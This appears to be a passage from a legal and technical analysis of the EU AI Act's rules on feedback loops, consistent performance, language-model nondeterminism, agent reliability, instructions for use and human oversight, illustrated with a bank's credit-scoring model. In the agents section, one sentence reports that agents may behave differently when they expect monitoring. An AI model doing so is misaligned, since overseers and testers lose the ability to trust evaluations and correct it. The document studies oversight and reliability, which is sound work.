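It is less clear whether the duty applies to a bank that retrains its model once a year. Nolte and colleagues take "continue to learn" to mean online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. AESIA also recommends its measures for systems that providers retrain in scheduled updates. The narrower reading fits the wording well, since the bank's model learns nothing between updates and the bank can inspect each version before using it. However, AESIA's approach fits the purpose of the rule better, because the feedback loop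 in the example occurs just as readily with yearly retraining. A cautious bank would follow AESIA's guide, although it isn't binding.

Limiting the duty to systems that keep learning makes some sense, because a fixed model cannot learn from its own biased outputs. But those outputs can still change the people and records it later assesses. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop, all of which could occur in lending.

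| Loop | What the system's decisions change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | People who hear of refusals in their neighbourhood stop applying |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A courier who can't borrow for a van earns less |
| Feature | The recorded data about a person | A refusal appears in the credit file and lowers the next score |
| Outcome | The outcome that the bank observes | A poor score brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
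| Model | The data available for training | The bank has no repayment records for people it refused |

Only the model loop depends on the model being retrained. The other four feedback loops can arise with a model that never changes, and the specific duty in Article 15(4) does not cover them in that case.

Other provisions of the Act partly cover feedback loops in fixed models. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider of a fixed model may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), because they can reduce the model's accuracy over time. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points to Article 10(2), which concerns biases in data "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 10(2) is not limited to systems that continue to learn, but it requires only appropriate measures, a weaker duty than reducing the risk as far as possible.

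A bank that uses another company's fixed model has even less to do under these rules. The 2026 amendment lets the bank use sensitive data to look for bias of this kind but does not require it to.

### What simulations have found

Feedback loops are hard to study in real organisations because nobody knows what would have happened without them. Simulations avoid this problem because researchers set the true values in advance. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) ran several simulations for *Bias in algorithms* (2022), using a simplified form of predictive policing, in which an algorithm decides where to send patrols. FRA assumed that a patrol made the police five times as likely to detect a crime.

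In one simulation, two districts had the same true crime rate, but 20% of patrols started in the first and 80% in the second. A simple rule that sent patrols in proportion to recorded crime kept the split at 20 to 80, preserving the original bias. When FRA replaced the rule with naive Bayes, a basic machine-learning method, all the patrols ended up in the second district after about 40 weeks.

FRA then ran the simulation ten times with naive Bayes, starting each run with equal patrols in both districts. All the patrols ended up in one district in five runs and in the other district in the other five. The model had turned random differences into a fixed pattern. Some runs took 75 weeks to reach this point and one took more than 400 (nearly eight years), so a test lasting a few months could easily miss such a loop.

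The figures don't predict how fast a real feedback loop would form, because the data were artificial and the system was fully automated. FRA acknowledges that in practice police officers would question the results and intervene. The mechanism is still relevant to the bank because, as FRA notes, a credit model learns about repayment only from people who received loans.

FRA also tested remedies. Correcting the historical data did not seem very effective on its own, but regularisation, a mathematical restriction that keeps predictions from becoming too extreme, had some success. In the credit example, pulling the 8% estimate halfway towards the true average of 5% would give 6.5%, which is below the cut-off. The bank would then resume lending to the group and could learn its real default rate.

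Crime reports from the public also slowed the feedback loops when reporting rates were the same everywhere, because people report crimes whether or not a patrol is nearby. FRA concludes that such systems need a "clean" source of fresh data that their predictions do not influence.

Later work suggests that replacing machine learning with something simpler is not enough to prevent biased feedback loops. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with hot spots policing, an older method that uses simple statistics to send officers to areas with high recorded crime. Both methods developed biased feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might have done worse in a longer simulation.

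An average over the test period can therefore favour the system that is deteriorating faster. The bank should also look at the trend, for example by simulating several rounds of lending and retraining and recording each group's approval rate after every round. It should use its own data, because the direction of a feedback loop depends on local conditions. In some of the Baltimore simulations, the bias tended towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies.

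Data from outside the loop can be biased too. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá in which Akpinar and colleagues used victims' crime reports instead of arrest data. The models still predicted too few hotspots in districts where victims reported a smaller share of crimes. If the bank bought repayment records from other lenders to fill its gaps, those records could also be biased, because those lenders chose whom to accept. A random sample of the bank's own refused applicants would cost more but provide better evidence.

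## Showing that performance stays consistent

The bank has declared a recall of 70% for its credit-scoring model and tested how far recall falls when incomes are missing. These results describe the model at the time of the tests, but Article 15(1) also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity "throughout their lifecycle". This is the Act's most direct demand for stability, but the Act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle".

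### How long the duty lasts

Article 12 requires that a system be able to record events over its "lifetime", not its "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues write that the two words may be synonyms, or that "lifetime" may mean the period in which people use the system, while "lifecycle" runs from the first design to decommissioning.

Taken literally, the broader meaning would require a model's accuracy to stay steady during development, which nobody expects because developers may change the model every day. Article 2(8) removes most of this problem by exempting testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. In practice, the bank has to show consistency from the day it starts using the model, or from an earlier pilot with real applicants.

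The word "lifecycle" may still affect how the bank designs its system. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could require providers to consider Article 15 during design, not only when the system is ready for release. The bank would then need to decide before release which outcomes to record, since it can't reconstruct them later.

The Act is less clear about when the duty ends. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the system's expected lifetime. If a software company states three years and a bank uses the system for five, the company could argue that its duty ended after the third year. But Article 15 refers to the lifecycle, and the Act does not say that the lifecycle ends with the expected lifetime. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) includes a long list of questions for providers, one of which is whether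 the instructions explain what to do after the expected lifetime is over. A company that explains this clearly is in a better position than one that does not.

### Four readings of "consistently"

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, cite a dictionary definition of consistency as "the quality of always behaving or performing in a similar way". The definition leaves open what has to stay similar, and there are at least four possibilities.

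| Reading | What the bank would measure | Fit with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| The level never falls below the declared one | Lowest recall over time | Good |
| The level varies little | Spread of recall over time | Partial |
| The same input gives the same output | Answers that change when the bank repeats a run | Poor |
| The same person gets the same decision after an update | Decisions that change between versions | Poor as a strict rule |

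The phrase "in those respects" helps to choose between them, as does Article 3(18), which defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose.

The declared-level reading fits both. If the model's recall drops from 70% to 60%, its accuracy has fallen and it has become less able to identify people who will not repay. If recall rises, nobody has reason to complain. The reading's weakness is that Article 15(1) does not mention the declared level. A provider could argue that the level only has to remain "appropriate", so a fall from 70% to 62% would be lawful if 60% were appropriate for this kind of loan. The declared level probably does count, because Article 13 describes it as the level that "can be expected" and deployers plan around it. However, this gives providers a reason to declare a lower level than they expect.

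Requiring the level to vary little is closer to the dictionary meaning, but it would make improvement a fault. A model whose recall rose steadily from 70% to 80% would be inconsistent, even though its ability to achieve its purpose had grown. This reading still has some merit, because a bank that plans its staffing around 2,400 flagged applications has a problem if the number swings from month to month, even if accuracy never falls below the declared level.

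Requiring the same output for the same input concerns individual outputs, which are not among "those respects". A model could answer a few applications differently on a second run and be just as accurate. Conventional models give the same output for the same input anyway. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026) compares conventional and language-model systems that recommend actions for students, submitting each case ten times. It treats the conventional systems' zero rate of changed answers as guaranteed by their design, with no experiment needed. It also argues that any higher rate makes audit records unreliable, because nobody can tell which recommendation was correct. That goes too far, because a log can show which recommendation a student received, and a system can give the same wrong answer all ten times.

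The strongest case for requiring the same decision after an update comes from Frohnapfel and colleagues, who read the Act as also covering individual performance. They argue that if equally accurate models disagree significantly about a person, none of them can make a meaningful decision about that person. They acknowledge that the forthcoming standards may not focus on individual performance. Requiring every decision to stay the same would be unworkable, because an update that corrects a mistaken refusal has to change the decision. A weaker rule would require the provider to know how many decisions depend on arbitrary details of training.

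*Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) measures this with a "decision flip rate", the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about a given person. If three of five versions would approve an applicant and two would refuse, six of the ten possible pairs disagree, so the rate is 60%. The bank could send such applications to a loan officer.

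No court has decided which reading is correct. The declared level is the most defensible legal minimum, and the bank has good reasons to measure the other qualities without making them conditions for using the model.

### Variance, floors and trends

Nolte and colleagues point out that machine-learning researchers often measure how performance varies over time by the variance of a metric, and suggest that low variance could count as consistent performance. They add that how much variation is acceptable depends on the context. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points. For monthly recall $r_1, \dots, r_n$ with average $\bar r$, it is

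$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(r_t-\bar r)^2}.$$

Suppose the bank compares two models over six months, and that the monthly figures are exact.

| | Fluctuating model | Declining model |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly recall (%) | 70, 66, 74, 68, 72, 70 | 70, 69, 68, 67, 66, 65 |
| Average | 70% | 67.5% |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Lowest month | 66% | 65% |
| Trend per month | +0.3 points | −1.0 point |

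The declining model is more consistent by standard deviation, although it gets worse every month. Standard deviation does not depend on the order of the months, so the declining model's figure would be the same if its recall had risen from 65% to 70%. It also does not depend on how high recall is, so a model that caught half of all defaulters every month would have a standard deviation of zero.

A floor solves the second problem. The bank could decide in advance that recall must not fall below 65%. Both models pass, but the declining one has no room left. To detect that, the bank also needs a trend test, for instance the slope of the straight line that best fits the monthly figures:

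$$b = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(r_t-\bar r)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}.$$

The declining model has a slope of −1 point per month, so it will probably be below the floor in the seventh month. The fluctuating model has a slight upward slope, mostly because its second month was poor.

The bank needs both tests because models fail in different ways. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Daniel Vela and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare and finance, then tested them on later data. Performance declined in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models deteriorated gradually, and others worked well for a long time before failing abruptly. The researchers replayed historical data, so 91% is not the share of deployed models that decline. A trend test can give early warning of a gradual decline, but in a sudden failure, performance may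 fall below the floor before any trend appears.

Both tests need fresh data. If the bank reruns its original test of 20,000 loans on an unchanged model, recall will be 70% every time, even if borrowers have changed since. The bank should also use recent applications when it repeats the missing-income test for robustness. Cybersecurity can decline even if neither the model nor the applicants change, because attackers invent new methods. Repeating last year's attacks is therefore not enough to show that a system is as secure as it was.

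### How large a fall the bank can detect

The monthly figures vary by chance, depending on which defaulters appear in a given month. Suppose the bank learns of 100 defaulters a month and can check whether the model had flagged each one. If the true recall is 70%, the standard error (about half the margin of error) is 4.6 points. An unchanged model will then usually have a monthly recall between about 61% and 79%, the same range as for the 100 self-employed defaulters in the accuracy test. Both series in the example lie within that range, so with so few defaulters the bank could not tell whether either model had changed. The floor would also cause false alarms, because a model with a steady true recall of 70% would fall below 65% in about one month in nine.

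The bank can reduce the noise by pooling several months. To detect a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

defaulters. The two constants correspond to a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real fall.

| Recall falls from 70% to | Defaulters needed | Time at 100 a month |
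|---|---|---|
| 60% | about 140 | 6 weeks |
| 65% | about 530 | 5 months |
| 68% | about 3,300 | nearly 3 years |

These numbers are for a comparison with a fixed 70%. If the bank instead wants to know whether recall has fallen since the original test, it has to allow for the uncertainty in that test, which had only 1,000 defaulters. Detecting a fall to 65% then takes about 1,200 new defaulters, or a year's worth.

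Testing for a trend is also slow. At 100 defaulters a month, the bank needs about 12 months to detect a decline of one point per month with the same error rates. By then, recall has dropped by 11 points. Running a separate test each month does not solve this, because if each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bank would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

The bank also learns about defaults late. EU banking rules generally treat borrowers as in default once a significant payment is more than 90 days overdue, and a bank may count defaults over the first 12 months of a loan. If the model's recall fell to 65% in January 2028, the bank would need all the loans it made from then until about mid-June to gather 530 defaulters, and it would not have all their outcomes until June 2029. Missed first payments would give an earlier signal, but many people who miss one catch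 up later.

Refused applicants are a harder problem because they leave no repayment records. If the bank refuses everyone the model flags, every default it sees is one the model missed. Recall calculated from the approved loans would be zero, however good the model was.

The bank could instead watch the default rate among the people it accepts. In the original test, 300 of the 17,600 borrowers the model passed defaulted, or 1.7%. If recall fell to 65%, the rate would rise to 2.0%. But it would also rise to 2.0% if recall stayed at 70% and economic conditions raised the overall default rate from 5% to 5.8%. The bank could therefore tell from the higher rate that something had changed, but not whether the model had become less accurate.

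To measure recall itself, the bank could again lend to a random sample of people it would normally refuse, say a tenth of the applicants the model flags. Among 20,000 applicants, this means 240 such loans, of which about 70 will default, and each default counts as ten in the estimate. The standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 1.4 if the bank had lent to everyone. The bank would therefore need almost four times as many applications for the same precision, and would take roughly 20 months instead of five to detect a fall in recall to 65%.

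Article 15(1) does not excuse a fall in performance just because nobody could detect it in time, but an authority can't expect proof that the data cannot provide. The bank's documentation should state how large a fall its checks can detect, how soon and with what probability. An authority could then reasonably ask whether the bank could have afforded a larger random sample, which is easier to answer than whether the model is "consistent".

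### Language models that change their answers

The bank's scoring model gives the same application the same score until somebody changes the model. Suppose the bank adds a language model that reads employment contracts and classifies each applicant's job as secure or insecure. The language model may classify the same contract differently on a second reading.

Part of this variation comes from the random choice of each token (a word or part of a word). Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable token. That should produce the same answer every time, but it often doesn't.

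Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In one experiment at that setting, Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. It gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight as "New York City".

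The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracts $10^{20}$, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

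The researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how its developers built on this work to offer repeatable output in SGLang, a widely available program for running language models. A bank that runs its own model can therefore get identical answers if it accepts slower responses, but one that rents a model over the internet can do so only if the supplier offers this.

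Not every difference between runs matters. "Queens" and "New York City" can both be correct answers, for example, because Queens is part of New York City. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences matter when they affect properties relevant to the process. For the bank, a differently worded summary of a contract is harmless, but rating the same job secure in one run and insecure in another is a problem.

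To find where such changes are likely, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (*Beyond Reproducibility*, 2026) ran four models of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters on several types of chip, with varying numbers of prompts processed together, and measured how much each token's probability changed. The changes were significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 but much smaller near 0 or 1, and similar for all four models. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, likewise attributes the variation that remains at temperature zero to the few items where two options are almost equally probable.

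For the bank, this means the instability mostly affects borderline applicants. Fu and colleagues suggest that the token probabilities from a single run may be enough to estimate the instability, without repeating every request many times. The bank could send contracts to a loan officer whenever "secure" and "insecure" are almost equally probable.

### How often the answers change

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites 2024 work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. If such variation were still typical, a provider could hardly declare an accuracy level from one test.

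Results from late 2026 are much steadier for decision models, a new kind of model that chooses among given options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on 1,273 exam questions, three times each. Four models chose the same answer all three times for every question, and the least stable model did so for 92.3% of the questions.

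The accuracy of one model in the study, JEV, varied by only about 0.3 points across three runs (88.30%, 87.98% and 88.14%), so it performed consistently under the declared-level and low-variance readings. But its answers to 24 questions, or 1.9%, differed between runs. If the questions had been loan applications, 24 people could have received a different decision by applying on a different day.

Cut-offs can add to the problem. JEV returned exactly the same set of probabilities in all three runs for only 45% of the questions. Freyer and colleagues give the example of a process that automatically accepts answers with a probability of 0.90 or higher. The same answer would go to a reviewer if its probability were 0.89 in one run, but would be accepted if it were 0.91 in the next. A provider that uses a cut-off should therefore test how often the final decision changes, as well as how often the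 answer does.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which five decision models each answered the same 50 questions twice. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. The researchers conclude that one run is adequate for estimating accuracy, which agrees with JEV's results in the medical study. However, 50 questions are too few to establish that a model's answers never change. A model that changed its answer to 2% of questions would have a better than one-in-three chance of showing no change in a test of this size.

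Neither study shows how consistent ordinary text-writing models have become, because Freyer and colleagues ran those models only once. They also warn that suppliers may have updated some models between runs without announcing it, so part of the variation may have come from these updates.

### Agents

The results for AI agents are less reassuring. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) tests a method for automatically preparing agents to process forms. An agent should submit valid forms and stop when a form has a problem. The researchers repeated the preparation three times, and the resulting agents submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the same 39 valid forms. The variance of the overall score understated how many cases had a different outcome, so a provider that reports only the spread of its scores could miss much of the instability.

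*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring an agent's consistency on each task separately. The tester runs each task several times, doubles the share of runs that succeed, subtracts 1 and squares the result. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Outcome consistency is the average score over all tasks.

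Two agents can both succeed in 80% of their attempts at ten tasks but differ in consistency. If the first always completes eight tasks and always fails at two, its consistency is 1. If the second completes each task four times out of five, its consistency is only 0.36. The first agent is easier to use safely because the deployer can assign a person to the two tasks it fails, whereas the second may fail at any task on any attempt.

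This measure has the same weakness as variance: an agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so a provider has to report it together with accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes consistency. A provider therefore can't assume a more capable model will also be more consistent.

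Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental than measurement, because accuracy requires a standard for what is correct and many of the tasks people give to agents have none. Their example is an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, equity and local priorities. Consistency has the same limitation, since people usually assess it by how much accuracy or robustness varies. They consider robustness the most suitable of the three concepts for agents, but criticise the Act for treating it mainly as resistance to technical faults.

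This argument is persuasive for tasks that are mostly judgement, but there may be fewer of those than it suggests. Even in the housing example, some results are clearly wrong, such as giving the same flat to two families or ignoring an eligibility rule. A provider can measure how often an agent makes such mistakes and whether the rate rises. Some forms of consistency can also be measured without a correct answer. Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes similar steps each time it attempts a task. But Article 15(1) requires consistency only in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and two different routes to the same result may be equally good in all three.

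An agent can also perform well in one place and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business. A second version, with better models and tools, did much better than the first in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Customers there behaved differently, and the agent was easy to exploit. A provider that tested such a system only in its own offices would have declared a level of performance that did not hold elsewhere. Test results are even less reliable when a model suspects it is being tested because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, agents may behave differently when they expect monitoring.

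### Models that another company controls

A provider that builds on another company's language model has to show that its system performs consistently, even though it does not control the model. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about as good as guessing. A provider that tested its application in March and assumed the model would stay the same would have been relying on an outdated result by June.

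Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank's compliance and software teams to develop 488 questions on Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV, adapted to a recruitment system that uses another company's model without further training. The three questions on consistency ask whether the design lets the provider check that accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are sustained, which technical measures guarantee this, and what limits the checks have, such as their frequency. Another question asks whether the provider has identified events that could cause errors in third-party systems, and the suggested evidence includes version control and monitoring for unusual outputs.

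The questions set no figures, so a provider could answer all of them and still have chosen a poor threshold. They are most useful for exposing what the provider doesn't know. According to Punzi and colleagues, the supplier of a general-purpose model has to give the companies that build on the model only part of the documentation it must keep for the authorities. The provider of the recruitment system is still responsible for meeting Article 15. The Act relies on written agreements to close this gap, but the AI Office has not yet published the voluntary model terms for them.

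A provider in this position should try to obtain a fixed version of the model and enough notice of any change to repeat the tests. If the supplier refuses, the provider can still rerun old tests to look for unannounced changes, although this provides no new information about a model that has stayed the same. For example, the bank could send the same 1,000 employment contracts to the language model every week. If about 2% of the classifications normally change between runs, and one week 8% do, the supplier has probably changed something, and the bank should repeat its accuracy tests before relying on the model again.

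## Informing deployers and enabling human oversight

Suppose the bank in the illustration had licensed its credit-scoring system from a software company instead of building it. The bank couldn't inspect the company's tests, so it would have to learn the results from the instructions for use that Article 13 requires. Its staff would also have to oversee the system, and Article 14 requires the company to make that possible.

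### What the instructions must contain

The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, these parts of Article 13(3) concern the system's behaviour:

| Point | Required information | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(ii) | Tested and expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | None |
| (b)(ii) | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may change those levels | None |
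| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| (b)(iv), (vii) | Means of explaining and interpreting the output | "where applicable" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for particular people or groups | "when appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data | "when appropriate" |
| (c) | Changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | "if any" |
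| (d) | Human oversight measures | None |
| (e) | Expected lifetime and necessary maintenance, including its frequency and software updates | None |

This goes further than Article 15(3), which requires the provider to declare only accuracy. However, the list doesn't mention consistency, so the company has to state the level that the bank can expect but not how much that level may vary from month to month. The closest requirement is to disclose planned changes and circumstances that may affect performance.

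### A useful entry and an empty one

An entry for the credit-scoring system might look like this. It is an invented illustration that uses the test results from earlier sections.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | At the standard cut-off, the system flags 70% of future defaulters (±2.8 points) and 8.9% of borrowers who repay. Of the people it flags, 29% default (±1.8 points). |
| Test data | 20,000 past loans, of which 5% defaulted. The data exclude refused applicants. |
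| Groups | For self-employed people, the system flags 70% of defaulters (±9 points). |
| Robustness | Without an income figure, the model flags only 10% of defaulters, so the system withholds the score and alerts a loan officer. |
| Circumstances | If only 2% of a bank's borrowers default, about 14% of the people flagged will default, not 29%. Higher unemployment or interest rates may make all these figures unreliable. |
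| Planned changes | The company retrains the model every year on recent loans, with the same inputs. It releases a new version only if that version flags at least 68% of defaulters in a new test. |
| Lifetime and maintenance | Three years. Every quarter, the bank should compare the default rate among accepted borrowers with the 1.7% found in the test. |
| Oversight | A loan officer can overrule any score. A manager can stop the scoring, which sends all applications to loan officers. |

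A vague entry might read: "The system achieves high accuracy on industry-standard metrics. Results may vary with data quality and market conditions. Trained staff should supervise its use." All of this could be true, but the bank couldn't use it to decide whether to score an applicant with no income on file, or whether a rise in defaults was normal. The entry also falls short of Article 13, because it doesn't specify the level of accuracy or name the metrics.

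Another advantage of the sample entry over the vague one is that later results can prove it wrong. If 3% of accepted borrowers default, the bank knows that something has changed since the test.

### Transparency for opaque models

Many accurate models are opaque. A credit model may combine thousands of small decision rules, and nobody can follow how they together produce a score. Article 13 allows such models as long as the system's operation is transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A loan officer must be able to find out what a score of 9% means and when not to rely on it, but doesn't have to be able to retrace the calculation. The company doesn't have to hand over its code or the model's parameters.

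Some tools explain an individual score by estimating how much each input raised or lowered it. These explanations could help a loan officer notice that the model relied on an outdated income figure. They are little help in judging whether the model still works well, because a model that catches 65% of defaulters can produce much the same explanations as one that catches 70%.

The problem is harder if the company builds its system on another company's general-purpose model. Punzi and colleagues warn that the bank may then struggle to oversee the system, either because a closed model's details are commercially secret or because even an open model is hard to understand, and that this ultimately affects the applicants.

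### The right to an explanation

Article 13 protects deployers, but people affected by a decision also have a right to an explanation under Article 86. Someone refused credit, for example, can ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

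The bank might answer that the system estimated the applicant's risk of default at 9%, that the bank's limit is 7%, that two missed payments counted most, and that a loan officer confirmed the refusal. It wouldn't have to add that the system misses 30% of defaulters, or that it used to miss fewer. The bank can therefore give a clear and honest explanation under Article 86 without telling the applicant whether the system is still reliable.

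Article 13 also may not guarantee deployers the information they need to comply with Article 86. Article 13(1) ties the appropriate degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. These include the deployer's duties of oversight and monitoring, but not the duty to explain decisions under Article 86, which is in a later chapter. A software company could therefore argue that it had complied with Article 13 even though its system gave the bank too little information to explain a refusal. The bank would still owe the applicant an explanation, so it should insist on explanation tools in its contract.

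Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and for loans it often does. The new Consumer Credit Directive, (EU) 2023/2225, has rules that apply from 20 November 2026. Under them, consumers can request human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision, if a lender used automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under data protection law if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank whose loan officers almost always follow the system may therefore have duties under that law, even if a person signs every refusal.

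### What overseers must be able to do

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- **Understand and monitor the system.** A loan officer should know that scores are unreliable without an income figure, and should be able to notice if every applicant from one branch suddenly gets the same score.
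- **Remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It is unusual for a product-safety law to name a psychological bias.
- **Interpret the output correctly.** In the illustration, a flagged applicant is more likely to repay than to default, which the word "flagged" hardly suggests.
- **Disregard, override or reverse the output**, or decide not to use the system at all.
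- **Intervene or stop the system** so that it halts in a safe state. For a credit scorer, this might be a queue of applications that loan officers work through by hand.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal and economic analysis of oversight, stresses that Article 14 requires a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. Article 14 doesn't require someone to approve every score, and only certain biometric identifications need individual confirmation.

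The Act splits the duty of human oversight between provider and deployer. Under Article 14(3), the provider builds oversight measures into the system, identifies measures for the deployer to carry out, or does both. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff and resources to carry out that oversight.

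The software company can therefore supply an override button, but only the bank can give its staff the time and permission to use it. Reviewing the 2,400 flagged applications takes loan officers 800 hours at 20 minutes each, but only 80 hours at two minutes each, and few officers will find many problems in two minutes. The Act sets no minimum review time, though an authority could argue that two minutes does not give officers the "necessary support".

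Article 27 also requires the bank to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how the bank will carry out human oversight and what it will do if risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints. The bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results. However, Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not expressly require anyone to test how well the loan officers and the system decide together.

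Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and on Article 26, and these may provide more detail. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists both subjects among the guidance planned for 2026.

### An experiment with lenders and recruiters

The Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested human oversight in a setting much like the bank's. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Germany and Italy.

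The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. They also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. The researchers therefore knew how every applicant had performed.

They used these data to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" AI predicted performance from age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" AI didn't use gender or nationality.

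Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Bankers decided whom to lend to and recruiters whom to hire, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. Some 460 participants decided alone, 474 received advice from the fair AI and 477 received advice from the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on the characteristics it used. The researchers also told participants which kind of AI they had and warned them that the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

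| Average result | No AI | Generic AI | Fair AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units repaid by the borrowers whom bankers chose | 109.1 | 109.8 | 107.2 |
| Units repaid by the borrowers whom the AI recommended | – | 119.8 | 114.9 |
| Sums solved by the workers whom recruiters chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums solved by the workers whom the AI recommended | – | 64.8 | 61.2 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and AI advice did not improve their results. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They would have earned more by always following the advice.

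Always following the generic AI would have been discriminatory, though, because it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The participants followed it as readily as the fair AI, and its advice shifted their choices towards men and away from Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but did not stop German participants from favouring German applicants.

The published accounts differ slightly on gender. According to the 2025 report, participants without AI favoured women. The generic AI reduced this bias overall, but among male participants it produced a bias against women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, describes a reversal without limiting it to male participants. In both accounts, the advice pushed people away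 from favouring women.

Participants also had little insight into their own behaviour. They rated the two AIs as equally fair, although they knew which one they were using. Those who reported relying on the AI were no more likely to follow it than those who didn't. A bank therefore can't find out by asking its loan officers whether they rely too much on a system.

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants afterwards. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The authority required under Article 26 may have little effect if the bank's culture discourages its officers from using it.

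Loan officers may do better in their real jobs. Guessing how many sums a stranger can solve from the stranger's age and income is an odd task, and participants earned only about €4 to €6 from their choices. The researchers also didn't test their models on separate data, so they may have overstated the quality of the AI's advice. Still, the participants were professionals who had explanations, a financial incentive and complete freedom to override the AI. Those conditions are much of what Article 14 is meant to create.

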